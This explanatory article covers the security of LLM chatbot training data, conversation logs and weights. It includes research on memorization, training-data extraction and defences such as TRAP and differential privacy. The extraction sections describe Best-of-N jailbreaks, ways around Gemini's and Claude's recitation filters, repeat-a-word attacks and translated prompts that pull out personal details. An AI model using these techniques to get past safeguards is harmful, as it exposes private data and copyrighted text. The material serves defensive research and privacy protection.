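# Securing an LLM chatbot's training data, conversation logs and model weights: confidentiality, integrity and availability

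## What are a chatbot's training data, logs and weights, and what does securing them mean?

A large language model (LLM) chatbot is a computer program that replies to messages in ordinary language, using a statistical model of text. The organisation that runs the chatbot, its provider, keeps three large stores of data. Training data is all the text used to set up the model, from web pages to hand-written examples. Conversation logs record what people typed or uploaded and what the chatbot replied, along with details such as times and devices. Model weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, that training produces and that determine the replies.

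Securing data means protecting its confidentiality (only the right people can read it), integrity (its contents are free of wrongful changes) and availability (people can get at it when they need it). The main concern differs between training data, weights and logs. Anyone can already read most of the web text in a training set, so the main worry there is tampering. Weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy, so a provider that sells access to its model worries first about theft. Logs need confidentiality because they hold what people told the chatbot in private.

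### From text to weights to replies

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a language model into learning and inference. In learning, the developer first runs an algorithm over a huge body of text, the corpus. The algorithm repeatedly predicts the next piece of a passage and adjusts the weights when the prediction is poor. The resulting model can continue a text but is erratic in conversation. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a much smaller set of labelled data, typically questions paired with good answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which uses ranked outputs. People or other software judge which of several replies is better, and training shifts the weights towards the preferred kind of reply.

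Inference means running the finished model. The program splits the user's message into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and uses the weights to calculate the probability that each token in the model's vocabulary comes next. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation, building whole sentences one token at a time.

That loop doesn't change the weights. A chatbot seems to remember what somebody wrote ten minutes ago because the program sends the earlier turns back through the model with each new message. This text, called the context, can also include the provider's standing instructions, saved notes about the user and documents the program has looked up. So a secret that a user types is at first in the context and the log, and it reaches the weights only if the provider later trains on that log.

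Training data comes from several different owners. Most of it is usually web text, which includes personal details that people posted years ago or that others posted about them. Publishers, archives and forums license other text under contract, so the provider may have a duty to them to handle it carefully. Employees and contractors also write example conversations by hand. These are a small share of the data, but they strongly influence the model's manner, and a competitor would like to have them. Users' chats are awkward to use because people wrote them to get an answer, often with no thought of training, and they contain things that nobody would post on the web. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists personal information, duplicated text, malicious documents and weak provenance (a poor record of where data came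 from) among the typical flaws of the collection stage.

Logs come in several kinds too, and a user normally sees only some of them:

- The visible history is the list of past conversations that the user can reopen or delete.
- Saved memories are short notes, such as a user's diet or the names of their children, that the program puts into the context of later conversations.
- Safety records are copies of exchanges that a filter or a reviewer flagged as possible abuse or as a sign of danger. A provider may hold on to these after the user deletes the conversation.
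- Technical telemetry covers times, device types, network addresses, message lengths and error codes. It need not include the conversation itself, though a careless error report can sweep some of it up.

Natanzi and Tang treat weights, context, logs, telemetry and memories as separate places from which private data can leak, and argue that each needs its own defence. For instance, a technique that stops a model from retaining training text does not protect a database of documents that too many people can open.

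### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The usual definitions of confidentiality, integrity and availability come from US law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, restated them in terms of what it means to lose each one in FIPS 199, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004).

A loss of confidentiality is the unauthorised disclosure of information, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, a software fault that mixes up two accounts can show a user a stranger's questions about a divorce in the list of past conversations.

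A loss of integrity is the unauthorised modification or destruction of information. Suppose somebody publishes a few hundred web pages with a false helpline number for a bank. The pages end up in the training data, and the next version of the chatbot gives the number to the bank's customers.

A loss of availability is a disruption of access to or use of information. For example, a flood of enormous prompts can tie up the provider's machines, so ordinary users get an error message. Natanzi and Tang also mention "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which harm the provider by running up its computing bill.

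These categories overlap slightly. NIST counts destruction as a loss of integrity, but wiping the logs also makes them unavailable. People who study language models also tend to define integrity more broadly than NIST does. Natanzi and Tang include the correctness of the model's behaviour, and Villa and colleagues include protection against incorrect or unreliable responses. Under these broader definitions, a chatbot that invents a court case has an integrity fault even if its weights are unchanged since training. NIST's narrower definition works better for protecting stored data, because an engineer can check whether a file has been altered far more easily than whether a reply is true.

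*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines security as protecting the system from malicious people, and safety as protecting the outside world from harm the system might do. On these definitions, the invented court case is a safety problem. The false helpline number starts as a security failure and also becomes a safety failure when a customer dials it.

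### How a failure passes from one store to the next

Text can pass from logs to training data to weights. A conversation becomes a log as soon as the provider stores it. The provider may then use the log as training data, depending on its policy and often on the user's settings. If it does, staff or software select conversations, clean them and perhaps label them for fine-tuning. Training leaves traces of that text in the weights, sometimes enough for an outsider to recover whole passages.

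If a nurse pastes a patient's discharge letter into a chatbot to shorten it, the letter is stored in the conversation log, where anyone who breaks in can read it. If the provider fine-tunes a model on its logs some months later, a copy of the letter goes into a training set that other people can open, perhaps at a labelling contractor. After training, the weights may retain some of the letter, and the model uses those weights to reply to millions of strangers. Deleting the conversation removes it from the nurse's visible history and may eventually remove it from the log, but it doesn't change the trained model.

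Tampering spreads the same way. If a provider ranks replies partly by users' ratings, a few thousand coordinated accounts can give high ratings to one kind of answer. Those false ratings enter the logs, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to favour that kind of answer. People also post the chatbot's replies on the web, where they can be collected into the next training corpus. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a similar loop, from data to model to action and back to new data, and coins the term "cross-layer cascade" for a failure that starts in one layer and spreads to others. The term is not yet common, but such failures are the main reason for treating the three stores together.

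Villa and colleagues recommend cleaning private data out of the corpus before training, or fine-tuning on the private data and letting only people with a right to see that data use the resulting model. The second option suits a hospital with its own chatbot but hardly suits a public chatbot. Cleaning requires somebody to recognise private material first, which can be hard because a discharge letter without a name may still identify the patient to a neighbour. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), so far only a working draft, includes a more general caution that some information carries no privacy risk until someone combines it with other information.

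### How bad would a loss be?

No provider can guard everything equally well, so each needs a way to rank what it holds. FIPS 199 contains a simple one, which US federal agencies must follow and private companies can also use. NIST still lists the February 2004 text as the final version.

The rater takes one type of information at a time and asks how much damage the loss of each property would do to the organisation or to individuals. The answer is low for a limited effect, such as minor financial loss or minor harm to people. It is moderate for a serious effect, which includes significant harm to people that stops short of death or life-threatening injury. It is high for a severe or catastrophic effect, and loss of life falls here. NIST writes the result as a security category, SC:

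SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

The rater may mark confidentiality "not applicable" for public information, but may never do so for integrity or availability. A system that holds several types of information takes the highest rating among them for each property, which NIST calls the high-water mark. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds sensor readings, which need no secrecy but rate high on integrity and availability, and office records, which rate low on all three properties. The system therefore rates low on confidentiality and high on integrity and availability. The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because an intruder who learned how the system works could do more harm than one who saw only the office records.

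Suppose a company wants to rate the logs of its health chatbot, where people describe symptoms, upload test results and ask about their medicines. GovRAMP's *Data Classification Tool* (2026), a guide for companies that sell cloud services to US state and local governments, sets out four steps: identify the types of information, take a provisional rating for each, adjust it, and determine the overall level. An adjustment can change a rating by at most one level, and the company must record its reasons.

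A provisional rating is easy to find, because US health agencies have already rated medical records. CMS (2011), the agency that runs Medicare, puts information about persons, medical history included, at moderate on all three properties. DHA (2015), the Defense Health Agency, makes moderate on all three the minimum for any of its systems that handle personal or health data. Moderate throughout is therefore the starting point, and a defensible set of adjustments might look like this:

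| Part of the log | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible history | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Saved memories | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Safety records | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Technical telemetry | Moderate | Low | Low |
| All logs on one system | High | High | Moderate |

The saved memories matter most. A wrong entry about a penicillin allergy goes into the chatbot's context every time the user asks about a medicine, and the user may act on the reply without a doctor, who might have caught the same error in an ordinary archive. This could plausibly cause life-threatening injury, so the integrity rating rises to high. The availability rating could rise too, because if the memories fail to load and the chatbot answers anyway, a missing allergy entry does as much damage as a wrong one. A moderate rating is fair only if the program warns the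 user that its notes are unavailable.

Safety records rate high on confidentiality because they gather users' worst moments in one place, such as talk of suicide or of a violent partner who would want to read it. The rating also depends heavily on the setting. NIST gives the example of three lists with identical fields (name, address and phone number) that cover newsletter subscribers, people who have applied for retirement benefits, and undercover police officers. By the same reasoning, the visible history of a chatbot about sleep habits can stay at moderate, while that of a chatbot for people with HIV probably should not. Telemetry stays at moderate even without any conversation text, because the fact that someone uses such a service can reveal something private about them.

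The low availability ratings are based on the assumption that losing an old transcript is only a nuisance for the user. A military clinic under the Defense Health Agency's (DHA) rule could not lower its ratings this way.

The bottom row shows a drawback of the high-water mark. Routine telemetry stored with the suicide reports needs the same protection as they do, which is a good reason to keep them on separate systems. GovRAMP goes further than FIPS 199 by reducing the three values to the single highest one, so the whole log system would be "high". NIST also requires password files and encryption keys to be protected as strongly as the most sensitive information on the system. CMS has system owners map information from creation to deletion, which for this chatbot would show whether the logs are used for training. If they are, the company has to take the suicide reports into account when rating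 the training set and the weights.

Health information is a category of "controlled unclassified information" (CUI), which US agencies must protect although it is not a state secret. NIST's draft repeats the rule that such information needs at least moderate confidentiality. But the definition on the National Archives' *CUI Category* page for health information covers what a health care provider, health plan, public health authority, employer, life insurer, school, university or clearinghouse creates or receives. A technology company with a chatbot for the general public does not clearly fit that list. The same symptom may therefore count as CUI at a hospital but not at the company, though its exposure would hurt the patient just as much.

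### Who the adversaries are

A FIPS 199 category reflects potential damage but not its likelihood, so NIST expects the rater to combine it with information about threats. Past frequency is a decent guide to the likelihood of accidents. Qi and colleagues point out that it is a poor guide for attacks, because an attacker can trigger a fault every time, even if ordinary use would trigger it only once in a million times. The likelihood of an attack depends on who might want to try it and what they can reach.

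Outsiders, from criminals to state intelligence services, have to break in or trick an employee to get the logs or the weights. They may be able to tamper with training data without breaking in, by publishing a web page that the provider's crawler will collect. Other users can use their accounts and the prompt box to try to draw out somebody else's data, send floods of requests, or submit misleading feedback. Suppliers include the cloud host, the labelling contractor and the developers of the software packages around the model. Natanzi and Tang warn that someone could tamper with the model files on their way to whoever runs them.

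Insiders already have access that other attackers must first gain. Natanzi and Tang say insiders can copy out data, misuse the logs, make unsafe policy changes and block a return to an earlier version of the model. The two recommend splitting duties between people, requiring approvals and keeping audit logs.

Those remedies don't work against the provider itself, which Natanzi and Tang list in the same table row as the insider. Unlike a rogue employee, the provider sets the rules. If its terms allow it to read conversations or train on them, doing so is authorised and therefore isn't a loss of confidentiality under NIST's definition. A user who never read the terms may see it differently. NIST's draft allows for that complaint by treating privacy as a separate discipline from security, with risks that can arise without any security incident.

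## What private material is in training data, and how can it get out?

Many of the people whose details are in a training set have never used the chatbot or seen its terms of service. A crawler copied a page that mentioned them. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) examines such personally identifiable information (PII) in Pile-CC, the general web portion of a public training corpus called the Pile. Its test set contains the text that comes before 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers. Nobody chose to include these details. Software assembled the corpus automatically and copied them along with the blogs, forums and news pages where they appeared.

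Text that a provider licenses or commissions is sensitive for other reasons. The publisher of a licensed novel worries about copying, since anyone can already buy the book. Examples written by hired experts are secret, and ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* attributes to them much of the progress models have made since the labs finished scraping most of the web.

The most sensitive material usually enters training data through fine-tuning on users' chats or a customer's own records. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) mention patient records, hiring files, student essays and support tickets, and point out that the data that makes a fine-tuned model valuable is often data its owner can't disclose.

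Private text can leave a training set in two ways. An attacker can copy the stored files and get everything in them, or question the finished model until it outputs pieces of its training text. Questioning the model yields only fragments, but it requires no break-in and sometimes only an ordinary account.

### Theft of stored training data

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to write training data for customers that include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In April 2026 it confirmed a breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

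*Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) traces the attack on Mercor to a hacking group called TeamPCP. The group compromised a security scanner and used it to obtain the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. On 27 March it used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of the library. They were online for only about 40 minutes, but any machine that installed one could have had its cloud keys and database passwords stolen. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have Mercor's data and began to auction it.

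It is less clear how much training data the thieves got. According to court filings and the hackers' claims, they took about four terabytes: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. Nolan wrote that reports of leaked customer datasets were unconfirmed. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, said the breach may also have exposed labelling rules and criteria for selecting data, from which a competitor could learn how a lab trains its models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects.

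The breach at Mercor, whose contractors produce training data, may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. By 23 April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the exposed material included facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

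Datasets were more clearly exposed at Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies. Inc. Russia reports that a cloud provider hosting some of the company's research machines had a security failure on 23 October 2026, and that attackers used it a day later to get into Fireworks's development systems. Fireworks said the exposed material included customers' datasets, model weights and billing details. Uber, one of those customers, is notifying almost 150,000 drivers that thieves took personal data such as their addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. It is unclear whether Uber had supplied those records for training. Fireworks suspects a group that steals access to AI models to use or resell it, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026). If so, the attackers may not have been looking for the drivers' records.

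Meta and Uber were affected without being broken into themselves, because each had given data or methods to a supplier that depended on someone else's software or machines. A customer can reduce the damage by sending only the fields the work needs and making the supplier delete them afterwards.

### How text gets out of the weights

Memorization means that a model has retained a particular passage of its training text. In practice, the model gives that passage a much higher probability than general knowledge of the language would explain. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage. A model may have memorized text that nobody manages to extract.

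The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so at the same per-token probability, a longer passage is less likely to be reproduced in full. If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage (about 37 words) a probability of 0.99, it produces the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, that falls to about 0.5%, and at 0.5 per token, to roughly one in a quadrillion.

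An attacker can try more than once, though. If the passage appears with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all n attempts miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.005 of extracting a text, an attacker has about a 39% chance of success in 100 attempts and about a 95% chance in 600. For small p, a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) considers p = 10⁻²¹, which would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The paper proposes calling text "extractably memorized" only if the model has memorized it and someone could extract it with a realistic number of attempts.

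The formula gives the chance that the passage appears, not the chance that the attacker recognises it. An attacker who wants a stranger's phone number and gets 600 different numbers still has to find out which is right. This is easier when one answer recurs, or when the attacker can check each candidate, for instance by dialling it.

An attacker can also learn something private without recovering any text. A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in the training data. *Foray into the security toolbox of large language models* (Leautier, 2025), written for the research lab of the French data protection authority, gives the example of a model trained on patients with one disease, where knowing that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. An attack's average success rate can hide the risk to individuals. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a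 2026 audit of medical imaging models in which the attack barely beat chance overall but identified some patients almost perfectly. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

### Extracting whole books

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues used only prompts to extract verbatim training text, including people's contact details, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues did the same to ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. ChatGPT eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it from the training data. Because OpenAI had not disclosed its training set, they compared the output with a large collection of web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

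Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether much longer works could be extracted from commercial models with their safeguards switched on. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on thirteen books, eleven of them still in US copyright. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, had memorized heavily. As a control, they added a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models were trained.

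In the first of two phases, the researchers gave the model a few opening words of the book and told it to continue exactly as in the original. They moved to the second phase only if the reply included at least 60% of the rest of the opening in one unbroken run. Gemini and Grok passed this test straight away. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) called Best-of-N, in which a program submits variants of the instruction, with shuffled words, odd capitals and look-alike characters, until one gets through. The researchers set a limit of 10,000 variants.

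In the second phase the researchers just kept asking the model to continue. They supplied no more of the book, so anything else that matched it had to come from the model. To score the output, they looked for runs of words shared with the book in the same order, joined runs that only a few words separated, and threw away everything shorter than 100 words. The score is the number of words left, divided by the length of the book. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, their results were:

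| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The table can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers tuned the settings differently for each one to recover as much text as possible, and each row is a single run. *Harry Potter* was one of the easier books to extract. Claude reproduced more than 94% of three others (*1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*), but most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. For the romance *The Duchess War* and the control novel, extraction failed in the first phase on all four models. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game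 of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words.

GPT-4.1's low score comes from a refusal at the end of the first chapter, so it isn't evidence that the model had memorized only that chapter. Retrying a failed request after a delay sometimes worked, and starting again from the first sentence of a later chapter could extract more text.

The researchers told the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The procedure still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period. Newer models have since succeeded all four, and the percentages may not hold for them.

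A famous novel is about the easiest text to extract, because copies and quotations of it are all over the web, whereas a hospital letter might occur in a training set only once. The study shows that model weights can retain long verbatim passages, and that these can be extracted despite commercial safeguards, but it doesn't measure the risk to a document like the letter.

### When a match is evidence

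A model can output a sentence from its training data without having memorized it, for example when the prompt includes the sentence and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper and colleagues tried this on OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public. The model correctly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 written later. Someone who tested only the training passages might have wrongly reported massive extraction.

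They therefore argue that a match counts as evidence only after a comparison with similar text the model never saw. The researcher runs exactly the same procedure on both and checks whether the training text scores higher than the unseen text does. If N unseen passages go through the test and k of them score at least as high as the suspect passage, the result is a p-value:

p-value = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

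If none of 99 unseen passages scores as high as the suspect one, the p-value is 1/100. A researcher who treats such results as memorization will wrongly flag a comparable unseen passage at most 1% of the time.

A longer match is stronger evidence that a model has memorized a passage. Cooper and colleagues gave a model 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and 5,000 later ones, and checked whether it continued them correctly. It produced the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, so chance and predictability could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage that had an earlier copy in the training data.

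This criticism applies most strongly to studies that count short matches. Cooper and colleagues single out a 2026 study that counted any matching run of five words and prompted the model with detailed plot summaries, which could have supplied some of those words. Another method searches for an odd string of characters that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and counts a string shorter than the sentence as proof of memorization. It found such strings for a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, which the model could not have memorized because it was trained long before then.

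The older findings hold up better. The 2021 definition of extraction was loose enough to include repeating a sentence on request, but Carlini and colleagues noticed this problem. In their attack, they kept only text that was unexpectedly likely compared with a second measure, such as its likelihood under a smaller model. Nasr and colleagues required exact matches of 50 tokens, the length at which the Wikipedia test gives almost no false alarms, and their prompts were unrelated to the text the model produced.

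The book study, which shares two authors with the criticism, did not complete the full comparison. Its control novel failed the first phase, so the second phase never ran on a book the models hadn't seen. Still, predictability seems unlikely to explain thousands of matching words from one opening sentence. When a model has the story but not the text, its output can look like GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones*, which had the right characters and similar events but scored zero.

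Cooper and colleagues also reject the opposite claim, that extraction proves nothing because models can complete real text that wasn't in their training data. The studies behind that claim didn't remove near-copies, so the training data probably contained versions of some of the "unseen" text, such as lines from the US Constitution.

They then applied the comparison to whole books in Llama 3.1 70B, pairing each with a later book by the same author. By this test, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. But only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The rest of the memorized text is in the weights in some form, but this kind of sampling won't recover it. Courts and regulators will have to decide whether such weights legally contain the book, or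 a person's data.

### What makes a model leak more

Repetition is the best-established cause of leakage. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) tested it by fine-tuning two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b, on 5,000 computer-generated patient records and 100 "canaries", which are planted records that each contained a unique invented drug name, such as Mabsartinib. Twenty canaries appeared once, 20 appeared four times, and so on up to 64 times. The study then measured how strongly each model predicted the drug name when given either the start of the record or a question about the patient. Canaries with more copies generally leaked more.

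The evidence on model size is mixed. Earlier research found that larger models memorize more of the text used in their initial training. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that size had no consistent effect on memorization during fine-tuning, provided that training stopped at the right time. But the models they compared had at most 1.4 billion weights, far fewer than a commercial chatbot.

Their study gives the most detailed account of how fine-tuning itself causes leaks. They used student essays containing real personal details, invented job applications, and real medical case reports with made-up patient identifiers. For the applications and case reports, they asked questions without supplying the document, such as the diagnosis of patient ZYRA-4927, which a model can answer only if it memorized the link between that identifier and the diagnosis.

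To measure memorization they split each dataset at random into two halves and trained one model, the target, on one half and another, the reference, on the other. For any token in the target's half, they define the target reference advantage (TRA):

TRA = log(probability under the target) − log(probability under the reference)

Both models learn the format of a phone number, so that knowledge cancels out. Only the target model was trained on this applicant's number, so any extra confidence it has in the digits shows up in the TRA.

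Longer training greatly increased memorization. Developers usually stop training when the validation loss, the model's error on text held back from training, is lowest. Memorization kept rising past that point and levelled off after roughly ten times as many passes through the data. Smaller datasets and higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each step) also increased it.

Models also memorized more when they couldn't answer a question by reasoning. In one test, the model had to give a portal number that a hidden rule derived from details in the application. When the rule was easy, the model learned it and memorized almost nothing, but when the rule was too hard, the model could reduce its error only by linking each number to its applicant's name.

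Stopping training early is therefore an easy precaution, and it removed much of the memorization. It helped least with rare, unpredictable details surrounded by ordinary text, such as a single patient's identifier in a file of routine letters. Validation loss is an average, so it can keep improving because of the ordinary text while the model is already memorizing those details.

### Cleaning the data before training

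Removing duplicates addresses the main cause, and earlier work found that it reduces extraction substantially. It works best on exact copies. Approximate copies also lead to memorization but are harder to find, since the same forum post may appear with a different header, a typo or a few lines missing. Deduplication also does little to protect a record that occurs only once in the data but is repeated on every pass of a long fine-tuning run.

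Removing identifiers means replacing names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details with placeholders. Zhao and colleagues did this with a filter from OpenAI and then fine-tuned models on the result. The models leaked the invented drug names about as much as after ordinary fine-tuning, because the filter doesn't treat drug names as identifiers. A rare drug name can still identify a patient, as can a discharge letter with the name removed.

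Zhao and colleagues had more success by having a language model rewrite every record and substitute plausible fictional details for any unusual enough to identify someone. This leaked less than plain paraphrasing and kept more of the benefit of fine-tuning. But in their own example, the rewriting replaced Mabsartinib, an invented drug, with imatinib, a real cancer drug, in the record of a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay. A model trained on many such records could learn false medical information. A hospital that uses a commercial model for the rewriting also has to send its raw records to another company, from which they could also be stolen.

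### Filters on the output

A provider can also check replies before the user sees them and block any that reproduce protected text. Ahmed and colleagues encountered several such safeguards and got around most of them. Gemini's service sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to a page about its protection against reciting copyrighted text. The researchers made this less frequent by setting the model's "thinking budget" to the minimum and telling it to continue without citation metadata. With Claude, lowering the maximum reply length from 1,000 tokens to 250 was enough to avoid refusals.

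A more basic weakness of exact matching is that it misses the same information when the wording changes slightly. A filter also needs a list of what to block. A provider can compile one for best-selling novels, but a list of private facts would itself need protecting.

A safeguard tested only in English will miss some leaks, because prompts in other languages can also extract private details. Nazare and colleagues took English passages containing email addresses or phone numbers and translated the text before each one into Italian, Spanish, French and German. They then had seven open models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, continue the translated text. The models still produced some of the details, although searches on a sample of the translations found no sign that these had ever been online. With translated prompts, models with better multilingual abilities reproduced a larger share of what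 they had leaked in English. Paraphrasing the passage, even in English, sharply reduced the leakage, so an attacker still needs something close to the original wording.

No output filter helps once somebody has the weights, because that person can run the model without it.

### Changing how the model trains

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues turned their measure of memorization into a remedy, which they call TRAP (target reference advantage penalty). They first train the reference model on one half of the data and freeze it. Then they train the target on the other half and add a penalty to its error on each token:

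error = −log(probability under the target) + w × max(0, TRA − m)

Here w is the strength of the penalty and m is a permitted margin. A token adds no penalty until the target's advantage exceeds m, so the model can learn anything present in both halves. The penalty doesn't require anyone to mark which words are sensitive.

The margin m also limits the probability of whole passages. If every token stays within it, the target gives a passage of L tokens at most e^(L × m) times the probability the reference gives it. For a ten-token phone number and a margin of 0.1, that factor is e, or about 2.7, so if the reference has practically no chance of producing the number, neither does the target.

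On the student essays and the medical cases, TRAP brought memorization down to nearly the level of a model that had never seen the records, with little loss in performance. The researchers tested models of up to 8 billion weights. Running the reference alongside takes about a third more computing, and the reference itself must also be trained. In the method's basic form, the final model learns directly from only half the data. Each secret must also be in only one half. If copies of the same letter fall into both halves, the reference memorizes it too and the penalty doesn't apply, so duplicates have to be removed first.

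### Differential privacy

TRAP has no guarantee that holds against every attack. Differential privacy does. It requires that adding or removing any one record should make little difference to the result of training. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

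Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) controls how far the probabilities can differ, and a smaller value gives stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails. Suppose a model trained without Anna's record would state her diagnosis in one trial out of a million. Leaving δ aside, training with her record at ε = 1 can raise that to at most 2.7 in a million. At ε = 8 the limit is about 3,000 in a million, or 0.3%. The true figure may be far lower, because the definition limits only the worst case.

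The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). The program calculates how each record would change the weights and caps the size of that change. It then adds random noise to the combined change, so that the effect of any single record is hard to detect.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b this way in 2026, with ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. Both models leaked much less than after ordinary fine-tuning, even for the canaries with 64 copies. The formal guarantee doesn't explain the result for those canaries, because it covers one record at a time. For 64 copies of the same record, ε grows to 64 × 8 = 512, which is too large to guarantee meaningful protection. The capping and the noise protected the copies in practice, but a hospital with 64 letters about one patient would have to treat everything about that patient as a single record to get a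 useful formal guarantee.

The guarantee in this experiment also covered only the fine-tuning. It didn't extend to whatever the two models had memorized earlier from the web.

DP-SGD reduces a model's performance. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, models trained with it did worse on unseen medical records than models trained with most of the other methods. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that DP-SGD lost most of the gains from fine-tuning. The loss is partly inherent for a chatbot that has to learn a rare diagnosis from a few cases, because DP-SGD limits how much a few records can influence the model.

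### Unlearning

These measures come too late for someone who discovers after training that a model can recite their address. The certain remedy is to delete the record and retrain the model from scratch, but that is far too expensive to do for each request. Unlearning is a family of cheaper methods that try to remove a record's influence from the finished weights. Typically, the developer trains the model a little further to make the unwanted text less likely, and includes other examples to preserve its general abilities.

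Leautier lists unlearning among measures that generally reduce performance or require money or skilled labour. Most of these measures have no formal guarantee. Usually only the model's developer can apply unlearning, so a company that rents access to a chatbot has to ask the developer to do it.

It is also hard to know whether unlearning has worked. Nazare and colleagues cite research in which a fact deleted in English typically survived, word for word, in Spanish or Chinese. The comparison test can't prove a deletion either, because a passage that fails it may still be in the weights, where a different prompt could retrieve it. Removing text too aggressively can also reveal what was removed. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that a protected model may rate its own training text as less likely than text it never saw. An attacker who notices this can reverse the test and look for unusually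 improbable passages.

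## Who can read conversation logs, and how have they leaked?

Deleting a conversation from a log is easier than making a model unlearn it, but until the provider deletes it, the log contains the full text together with the user's account details.

Conversation logs are often more private than a search history. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Penny for Your Prompts* that a search query is usually a few keywords, while a prompt often explains the situation behind the question. Someone who searches for "anxiety medication" might be writing an essay, but someone who tells a chatbot that they feel anxious, can't sleep and wonder about medication has described their own health. The next few messages may add their age, job and the other medicines they take.

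Most chatbots give each conversation a title that sums up the user's question. Someone who steals the logs can search these titles for users who asked about debt or abortion, without reading the conversations. Logs also expose people who never used the chatbot, such as the patient in a nurse's discharge letter.

### Who can read a chat

Users can read their own conversation logs, and so can anyone who gets into their accounts. Some of the provider's staff and contractors can too. OpenAI says authorised people may open a ChatGPT user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models.

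Google has people review a subset of chats with its chatbot, Gemini, and uses their suggestions to improve its models. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Users can keep future chats out of this work by turning off the "Keep activity" setting, but reviewers may still read them for safety reasons. Google tells users not to type in anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

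An employer that provides ChatGPT workspace accounts can set a retention policy that deletes chats, and can use a compliance API to access files that employees have saved in their libraries.

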